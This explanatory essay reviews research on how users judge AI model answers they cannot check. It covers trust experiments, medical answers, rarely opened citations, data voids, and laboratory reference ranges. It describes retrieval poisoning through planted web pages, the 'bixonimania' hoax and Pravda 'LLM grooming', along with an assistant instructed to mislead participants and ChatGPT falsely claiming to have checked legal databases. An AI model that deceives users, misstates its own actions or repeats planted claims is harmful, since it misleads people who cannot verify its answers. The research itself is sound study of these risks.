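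A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound. Goldman pointed out that she can still watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. With a single adviser, she can judge only how well the argument is presented. Among people, a well-presented argument is some evidence of knowledge, because those who learn to talk like a physicist usually pick up some physics too. Magnus argues that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots, since they can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is right.

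A user can still reject an absurd answer. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of the names don't match without knowing any philosophy. An error about an anion gap would rarely be so obvious.

Users with no competing source can't check whether other experts agree with an answer. Asking the same assistant again doesn't provide that check, because the second answer isn't independent of the first. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Assistants can now search the web and link to what they find, so users may be able to find other experts' views by opening the links.

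Language models can have credentials too, but weaker ones than a doctor's. Models have passed medical licensing exams, and a company can publish the scores. But a score is an average over many questions for one version of a model, and companies change their models often. A doctor's license doesn't guarantee any particular answer either, but a patient can complain to the board that issued it.

A user can also learn something about the interests behind an answer by finding out who owns the assistant and how the company earns money. This helps if she asks which AI subscription to buy, but it helps little with a question about bicarbonate, where the company has no obvious reason to prefer one answer.

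The remaining evidence is the assistant's track record. Goldman observed that novices can't assess some expert claims at first but can easily check them later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A user who never gets feedback on an answer can judge the assistant only by its record on other questions.

### An assistant that is always wrong

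*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a November 2026 study by Cameron Jones and colleagues, tested how people use such a record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

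In the first four conversations, the researchers set the assistant's track record by assigning it an answer to defend each time, so that it was right in all four, in two or in none. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of people who switched to its answer.

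| | Average confidence beforehand | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Experiment 3 is the most rigorous of these because it randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Everyone started the fifth conversation nearly certain of the right answer, and the assistant argued for the wrong one. With feedback, people followed the assistant far less if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. People without feedback therefore showed no sign of having learned to avoid the bad assistant, though the difference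 could easily be due to chance and doesn't mean that they preferred it.

Experiment 2 comes closer to an uncontested question, since its 128 participants were unsure of their answers and got no feedback. About nine in ten switched answers, regardless of the assistant's record. But people who are nearly guessing often change their minds anyway. By the researchers' formula, around 40% of them would switch by chance, compared with 3% of the confident people in Experiment 3. The assistant's own effect was therefore large in both experiments, and the raw percentages exaggerate the difference between them.

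Feedback about an assistant's errors didn't stop many unsure people from following it. In Experiment 1, 61% of them adopted the answer of an assistant they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. When people report low trust in AI in polls, that is therefore weak evidence that they will ignore its answer when they have no firm view of their own.

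Participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation, though the researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. People mostly lost that trust when feedback exposed errors. On uncontested questions, nothing exposes the errors, so people may keep trusting the assistant even when its answers are wrong.

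### People as advisers, and the pull of the truth

Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers, using US adults recruited online. All participants got feedback, and none were told whether their adviser was a person. They ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, 90% of participants switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

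The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Such explanations may have made people less likely to believe them, even though their answer was right. The experiment therefore can't show that people would trust an AI over a doctor or a physicist.

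Even without feedback, users have some protection if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the assistant's record couldn't explain the result, and found that it won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. But this advantage depended almost entirely on how confident people already were. In their statistical model, it was about 17 percentage points for people who started out 90% confident and only one point for those who started out 50% confident. Confidence was also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

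Several features of the study limit how far it applies. Participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one US university, averaging 21 years old, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. The questions were puzzles in which they had no personal stake. All five conversations took place in one session, whereas many people have used the same assistant for years. The model had been instructed to defend an assigned answer, while an ordinary assistant usually gives the answer its training favors. The experiments show how little protection people have when an assistant is wrong, but they don't estimate how often assistants are wrong.

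### Detail, tone and the look of a medical answer

When users have neither feedback nor another adviser, an answer's wording is one of the few cues they have left. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested two aspects of wording on 304 Americans. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, read an AI response and then judged them again. The responses contained many or few facts, statistics and citations, and their tone varied from hedged ("might", "possibly") to emphatic ("clearly", "without a doubt").

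Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides. Perhaps a reader who disagrees becomes suspicious when an answer admits no doubt. Uncontested questions involve less disagreement to trigger that suspicion.

People's responses also depended on how strongly they held their initial beliefs and whether they thought the AI agreed with them. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, each additional ten points of initial confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by between 11% and 24%, depending on the experiment.

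A hedged tone can be useful if it leads people to check. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer. But a patient who can't verify the answer may just become more worried.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study of medical answers. NEJM AI published it in 2025 under a slightly different title. The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each one.

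| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and in a separate experiment they did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. They found the AI's answers easier to understand, although scores on a standard readability formula showed no difference. Readers who can't judge an answer's content can easily mistake a clear answer for a correct one.

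Shekar and colleagues conclude that people "overtrust" AI advice, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. An answer could count as low accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the other said "yes", so some answers in that group weren't clearly wrong. The doctors' replies used for comparison came from an online forum, and some were terse or garbled. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI, so it is hard to fault the public for missing one. The study also used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, and participants were imagining that they were the patients.

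Another experiment added labels naming the source. The label "doctor" increased trust in the accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the less accurate ones. This suggests people were responding to something in the content, even if they couldn't have said what.

### Citations that few people open

Links in an answer can supply the missing second source, but only for users who open them, and few do.

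*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for pages without a summary, and stopped browsing altogether in 26%, compared with 16%. The study was observational, so the questions that trigger summaries may need less reading, but the differences remained after the researchers accounted for how people phrased their searches.

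The best figures for ChatGPT come from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which used records of desktop browsing in US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

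These numbers are only an indirect measure of whether people neglect sources, because many people were using ChatGPT to draft or calculate, and many answers had no links to open. The monthly figure rose over the period, from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%, as OpenAI gave more users access to web search. When people were browsing academic sites around the same time, 12.9% of sessions led to an outside visit. The rate was among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites, though one might expect them to be looking things up there.

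People rarely open sources even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked on about 12% of references for ChatGPT and a smaller share for the others, yet their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, but its participants had more reason to check sources than most users do.

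People don't seem to click links most often in the answers that most need checking. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives an average click rate of 5.5% for links in reports that a language model graded as better and 3.8% for links in those it graded as worse. Users may have been following up promising papers rather than checking the reports' claims.

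Links can make an answer more convincing even when users don't open them, but they probably shouldn't. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news and found no significant relationship between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but links clearly don't prove that an answer is accurate.

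### Whether trust carries over from questions people can check

Most people who ask an assistant about a lab result have already used it for other things. They may have tried its recipes or spreadsheet formulas and seen whether they worked. It is natural to extend the trust gained this way to answers they can't check.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues provide direct evidence that people are more likely to accept a false answer they can't yet check if they have seen the assistant's earlier answers confirmed. In Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 67% of people to abandon a correct answer when they had seen four of its earlier answers confirmed as right. It persuaded 38% when it had been right just as often but nobody had confirmed its answers.

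An assistant's earlier errors reduced later trust only when someone confirmed the errors. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, people often resisted false claims in the early conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about. An always-wrong assistant persuaded them in 53% of those disagreements, compared with 83% for an always-right one. By the final question, the difference had disappeared. Participants were apparently confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

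Four correct answers are some reason to trust an adviser, but not a strong one. Someone who answers two-choice questions by flipping a coin will get four out of four right one time in 16, and someone who is right 70% of the time will do so about one time in four. Even 20 correct answers in a row are only moderately reassuring, because an assistant that is wrong 14% of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in 20.

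Using an assistant's record on checked questions to judge an unchecked answer assumes that the questions are similar in subject and difficulty, and that the same version of the assistant answered them. A record of working spreadsheet formulas is good evidence that the next formula will work, but much weaker evidence that an answer about a patient's anion gap is correct.

People can judge a source by checking it against what they already know, a method Magnus calls calibration. He says it usually works because an encyclopedia that is right about everything a reader already knows is unlikely to become unreliable exactly where her knowledge ends. He argues that chatbots are different, because ChatGPT could give a good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then get an obscure but closely related thesis badly wrong.

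His example used ChatGPT 3.5, and current models are far more accurate. A more lasting reason to doubt calibration is that people tend to know about subjects many others have written about, and AI models learn largely from what people have written. The assistant may therefore be less reliable on roughly the same subjects the user knows less about, where she most needs to know whether to trust it.

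How far trust spreads from one subject to another is less clear. Jones and colleagues drew their track-record questions and their final question from the same set of puzzles, so they couldn't test this. In the older KFF poll, far fewer people trusted chatbots on health than on cooking or technology, which suggests that people don't automatically extend trust from one subject to another. But what people say in a poll may not match what they do, since the students who rated an assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability still mostly took its advice.

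## What assistants say when little reliable material exists

An assistant can search the web for things its training did not cover, but searching helps only if someone has published something reliable. In a data void, such as an obscure herbal supplement that only its seller has written about, an assistant may repeat the poor material that exists or make a plausible guess. It may also tell the user that it found too little reliable information, which is usually the best answer.

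### Why search engines return poor pages

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Rare terms can mislead people when they return only a few pages, most of them bad. A search for "basketball" has an almost endless supply of good pages, and a random string of letters returns no pages that could mislead anyone.

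A search engine ranks existing pages using signals from the pages themselves, such as their text and links, and from earlier searchers. On a rare term both are scarce, so a poor page can reach the top because it has no competition. Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every US town. Anyone who published a new page about the place could have reached the first page of results fairly easily. A first-page position matters because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

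In the 2019 edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd list five types of void that manipulators exploit.

| Type | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have published much about it | After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, early searchers found posts falsely linking him to the left-wing Antifa movement |
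| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and then spreads it | "Crisis actors", a conspiracy theorists' label for survivors and parents after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting |
| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term while people still search for it | "Social justice", where hostile writers came to supply much of the newer material |
| Fragmented concepts | Different groups use different words for the same thing | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate sets of pages about one scandal |
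| Problematic queries | Reputable writers rarely address a loaded phrase | "Did the Holocaust happen?", which brought up pages by Holocaust deniers |

A data void can exist for years before people come across it. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), the term "crisis actors" reached national news six years after Sandy Hook, following another shooting. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does little good, because new ones can replace them until somebody publishes something better.

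The herbal supplement doesn't fit any of the five types well. Its data void exists because hardly anyone cares about the topic, as with Harrold-Oklaunion, and the seller can have the only page without manipulating anything. Most research on data voids concerns politics, so it is more useful for understanding propaganda than supplements, spare parts or county bond measures.

### When checking makes things worse

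A user who doubts an answer can search for a competing source, but in a data void the search may turn up only pages that repeat the same error. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments on people who used search engines to check news stories (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Nature, 2023).

In the first experiment, participants judged three articles within two days of publication. The researchers encouraged a random group to search online and told the others not to. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that, among 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. This increase is relative, so the change in percentage points was smaller.

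In another experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 17.6% of those who had correctly doubted a false article changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their rating to false. The effect also appeared three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and for heavily covered news about COVID-19.

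The last experiment gives the best evidence that data voids were responsible. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. According to CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*, the researchers judged those results using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news websites. The harmful effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Iyer adds that publishers of false stories often repeat distinctive phrases, so a reader who copies one into a search engine finds other sites telling the same story. But the researchers did not assign the quality of the results at random. People with low digital literacy tended to get worse results and may also have been easier to mislead.

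Searching online does not always make people believe misinformation more. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos and then searched the web, after which their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already found the videos fairly unconvincing, which may have affected what they looked for.

### From a question to a cited answer

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, illustrate what an assistant does with a void by inventing a supplement called Ulvexa. A swindler has made up the name, written a few web pages about it and recommended it on a forum for parents. A parent then asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for her child. The answer takes shape in four steps:

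1. **Query.** The model's training data contained nothing about Ulvexa, so the model generates search queries, which include the unusual name.
2. **Retrieval.** A search engine returns the pages that match. Only a few do, and the swindler wrote them all.
3. **Synthesis.** The model writes a single answer from those pages, in the same style it would use for a question about cholesterol.
4. **Citation.** The answer links to some of the pages.

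On an ordinary search results page, the parent might have noticed, without clicking on anything, an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no hospital or regulator among them. The assistant instead shows her fluent paragraphs and a few links that look much like those in a well-supported answer. She would have to open the links to discover the difference, and browsing records suggest that few people do.

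Even a careful reader sees little of what an assistant retrieved. In a side study of difficult research questions, Guerra and colleagues analyzed 229 pages that ChatGPT had cited and 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited. When an answer has only two links, a user can't tell whether the assistant found only those two pages or chose them from fifty.

An assistant could also do better than a results page by pointing out that every page about Ulvexa seems to come from the seller. Search engines occasionally show warning banners, but they mostly leave users to notice this themselves.

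### One planted page

To find out how often assistants give such warnings, Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids. They made up harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

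The planted pages appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%). Seven of these listed the page as a source without using its content. Of the other 149, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed any doubt about the material. The remaining 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on planted content without either.

The user's wording mattered more for the warnings than for whether the material appeared. The table pools the results for the three assistants.

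| Wording of the question | Answers in which the planted page appeared | Share with a warning, where the answer cited or used its content |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Skeptical | 28% | 41% |

The differences in the middle column could be due to chance. Skeptical questions were clearly more likely to bring a warning, but most answers to them that used the planted material still gave none. Neutral questions got the fewest warnings, and a person with a weak prior belief has little reason to ask skeptically.

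Whether a planted page appeared in an assistant's answers depended most on how easily search engines could find it. Planted pages on an established website appeared in 56% of answers, while those on obscure new sites never appeared. Much of an assistant's protection therefore comes from the search engine's ranking. Among the types of void, false claims about recent events reached answers most often. Conspiracy theories did so least often, perhaps because loaded questions make assistants more cautious.

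The 31% figure applies only to people who already have the planted idea in mind, because every question contained the invented term or claim. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would be less likely to come across Ulvexa. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because a real seller or propagandist can publish many pages that appear to confirm one another. The researchers did not test well-covered topics for comparison, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models tested.

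### A disease that never existed

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation by Nature, describes an earlier hoax that reached people who had never heard the planted term. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, found that few of her students understood where AI models get their training data. To show how text from the web ends up in AI answers, she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that they linked to computer screens and described as causing sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

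In early 2024, the team posted two blog articles and two preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. They made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. They named the lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "lying loser". In the papers, they credited funding from the Galactic Triad and the Lord of the Rings, and thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

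By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, but others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light, so a person with a real symptom could have received the false diagnosis without asking about bixonimania.

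According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India also missed the jokes and cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. They had presumably not read the preprints. In this way, a false claim can gain a respectable source that another assistant may then find.

The answers appeared within months of the first posts. Because developers usually finish collecting training data well before they release a model, this timing suggests that the assistants found the papers through web search. The published accounts quote striking answers but don't give the number of questions asked, so they can't show how often this happened, and the models are now old. The hoax has also drawn enough attention to fill the gap in reliable material. Bixonimania has a Wikipedia page, and someone who looks it up today will find out that it's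 fake, but a thinly documented supplement may never get that kind of attention.

### The dispute over Russian propaganda

Researchers disagree about how often assistants repeat false claims from data voids outside staged tests. The best-known dispute concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that is separate from the Soviet newspaper in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

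They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that it targeted chatbots rather than human readers. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the network has about 150 sites and copies its material from other sources, including Russian state media.

A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures. The team put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used them to support a false claim.

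#### How the questions affect the result

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds, and each question produced 32 answers:

| Questions | Example | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 14 of 160 (9%) |
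| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories in Armenia? | 20 of 160 (13%) |

An audit that tested only widely debunked claims would have found no links to Pravda, while one that tested only obscure details would have found them in an eighth of answers. Neither figure measures how often assistants get ordinary questions about Ukraine wrong, because both teams started from known falsehoods.

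The wording of a question has a similar effect. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the extremism and disinformation think tank ISD, analyzed 300 chatbot answers about the war. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers to demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to Pravda. These percentages don't measure false answers, because a chatbot can cite a Russian ministry simply to report Moscow's position.

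#### How the researchers counted

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. But The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive, so NewsGuard evidently had a separate category for debunking. It is harder to check whether its analysts sorted the answers correctly because, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding scheme.

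Their own coding was strict in the other direction, counting an answer as supporting a claim only if it confirmed the claim. They also told each chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no". Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim, ten said that reports conflicted. These count as successes in the 5% figure, but a reader with no prior view could conclude from them that an invented story is an open question.

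The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots, and the companies may have changed their systems between March and April. Alyukov and colleagues used only 13 questions, so replacing two or three could have changed their results noticeably, however many times they asked each one.

#### Common ground

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that nearly all the leading chatbots correctly described the Bucha massacre, which news media covered in many languages. But several repeated a story about a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor.

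Researchers disagree about whether Russia is exploiting these gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda copies and translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject, which would be an odd way to target gaps. Russia's intent matters for deciding how to respond to it, but someone who asks about Jepp Hansen gets an equally wrong answer either way.

Poor sources may not explain all the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that chatbots made up some answers. They think this is unlikely because several chatbots endorsed the same claims, and separate systems would rarely invent the same story. But each question already contained the false claim, so a chatbot could endorse it just by answering "yes".

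### Filling the gap without any source

When an assistant has no material on part of a question, it may answer that part anyway. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a small pilot study, tested this by giving models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. In one case, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge for migrants, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the material includes the facts that the user must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but leaves out what the payment buys. Nothing in this material supports the conclusion that healthcare is free for everyone, though that conclusion is easy to draw.

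Mohammadi wrote 30 such cases from five scenarios and ran each five times on two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A separate run of Haiku judged the answers. Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added two sentences telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rate fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

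The models could therefore hold back from answering, but usually didn't unless instructed to. With the instruction, Llama failed to answer only 7% of the parts it could have answered from the material, and Haiku answered all of them.

Mohammadi counted any claim that went beyond the material as unsupported, even if it was true, so the 71% figure is not the share of claims that were false. But a user who can't check the unsupported claims can't tell which ones are true.

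The results also depend on the judge. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same answers, Haiku's rate was 85% without the instruction and 2% with it. By Sonnet's scoring, Haiku added something unsupported to 17% of the parts that the material did cover, even with the instruction. Typically, Haiku stated something more firmly than its source did. For instance, "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became an unqualified requirement of 6.5. Readers would find this hard to notice because the number is right and the link would lead to the correct page. Mohammadi himself often disagreed with the judges about such cases, matching Haiku's scores on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22.

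Models that search the web face a different task because they can look for more material. An instruction to rely only on sources could backfire if the only source is a planted page. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Yohanes Setiawan in which telling small models to hold back worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A similar instruction might stop an assistant from inventing facts about Ulvexa when no pages about it exist, but not help once the swindler has published one.

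### How often people meet a void

Nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary questions concern a data void. Alyukov and colleagues think people rarely encounter disinformation this way, because the user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must also fail. Their reasoning is plausible for war propaganda, which AI companies watch for. It is less reassuring for a seller's exaggerations about an obscure supplement, which are unlikely to trigger the same safeguards.

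Voids are more common in some languages than in others. Sadeghi cites tests by The Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Maristany de las Casas found little difference among English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have far more speakers than those five. A topic that is well covered in English can therefore have very little reliable material in Gaelic.

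Information voids also occur on subjects that interest many people. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data* compared the supply of reliable content about COVID-19 vaccines with public demand for it in six European countries from January 2020 to April 2021. Supply repeatedly fell short of demand around major vaccine events, and misinformation increased at the same times.

Most questions about lab results are not in a void. The medical literature on the anion gap is extensive, so if an assistant misreads the Friday patient's result, missing sources are probably not the reason. But her question could be partly in a void if she adds that she takes an unusual supplement and a particular blood-pressure drug, because she may find good pages on each but nothing on how they interact. In Mohammadi's tests, models tended to fill this kind of gap.

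Voids are therefore probably uncommon among all the questions people ask, but much more common among uncontested ones. When little reliable material exists, the assistant has poor sources and the user has a harder time finding anything that contradicts its answer. Even a small share would affect many people. If a hypothetical 1% of the 40 million people who OpenAI says ask ChatGPT about health each day had a question in a void, that would be 400,000 people a day. AI companies could measure the real share by recording which searches their assistants run and how many credible pages come back. Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

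## Errors in reading medical test results, and whether anyone catches them

An AI assistant can draw on thousands of good pages about a blood test and still misread one patient's result. Those pages describe people in general, but the meaning of her result depends on her age, her medication and the laboratory that measured it. A doctor can find most of this information in her record, while an assistant usually has only what she types or pastes.

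### Why labs flag healthy people

A reference range usually leaves out 5% of healthy people, so a lab flags about one healthy person in 20 on any given test. Most people have several tests at once, which raises their chance of getting at least one flag. If a panel had 20 independent tests, that chance would be about 64% for a healthy person (1 − 0.95^20). The same calculation gives 51% for the standard US metabolic panel, which has 14 tests.

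Real tests are not independent, so the true figures are usually somewhat lower. Suppose the Friday patient's sodium is 140, her chloride 105 and her bicarbonate 31, which is slightly high. Her anion gap is then 140 − 105 − 31 = 4, which is slightly low. With a bicarbonate of 27, the gap would have been 8 and the lab would have flagged nothing, so one small rise in bicarbonate produced both of her abnormal results.

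"It's probably nothing" is a good guess about a mildly abnormal value on a routine panel, so it is easy to overrate an assistant's accuracy. If two in every 100 such values needed action, an assistant that reassured everyone would be right 98% of the time but would miss both patients who needed help.

Some limits on a lab report are based on risk instead. Labs usually flag total cholesterol above a level that doctors associate with a higher risk of heart disease, regardless of how many healthy people exceed it. For HDL, the "good" cholesterol, doctors worry about low values.

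### Right in general, wrong for this patient

To get from a flag to a meaning, a reader needs several facts that may not be in the question.

| What the reader needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Sex | A hemoglobin of 12.8 g/dL is below most labs' range for men and within most labs' range for women |
| Age | A level of alkaline phosphatase that is ordinary in a growing teenager would be high in an adult |
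| Medication | Some diuretics, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure, raise bicarbonate |
| Trend | A creatinine that climbs from 0.7 to 1.1 mg/dL in a week may stay within range but can signal a kidney injury |
| The lab's own range | An anion gap of 5 is low on an older range of about 8 to 16 and normal on a range of about 3 to 11, which suits many newer instruments |

Suppose an assistant tells the Friday patient, correctly, that slightly high carbon dioxide is common and usually harmless. If she takes a diuretic, the drug may have caused the high result by raising her bicarbonate. It can also lower potassium, so her doctor may want to check that too. The assistant's answer leaves this out, and she would probably find the same incomplete answer on a medical website. A second source can catch this kind of error only if it takes her circumstances into account.

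People who ask about a test result online often leave out the lab's range, so the assistant has to supply one. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, tested how consistently three older ChatGPT models do this. They asked for the normal limits of various tests 726,000 times, always for an imaginary 30-year-old of the same height and weight, and analyzed 246,842 of the replies. For a typical test, the standard deviation across replies was about 16% of the average for the upper limit and about 27% for the lower limit. An upper limit that averaged 40 might therefore be 34 in one reply and 46 in another. Limits varied most for tests that labs have not standardized, such as some tumor markers. In one reply, a model multiplied the range for a transplant drug, 50 to 200, by the patient's weight in kilograms and gave 3,500 to 14,000.

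GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, was nearly four times as consistent on upper limits as the oldest, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. The test was also artificial, because Meyer and colleagues told the models to reply only with numbers and units. They excluded replies that broke this rule, including some that gave the best possible advice, to use the range on the lab report. A patient can avoid the problem by pasting in that range along with the value.

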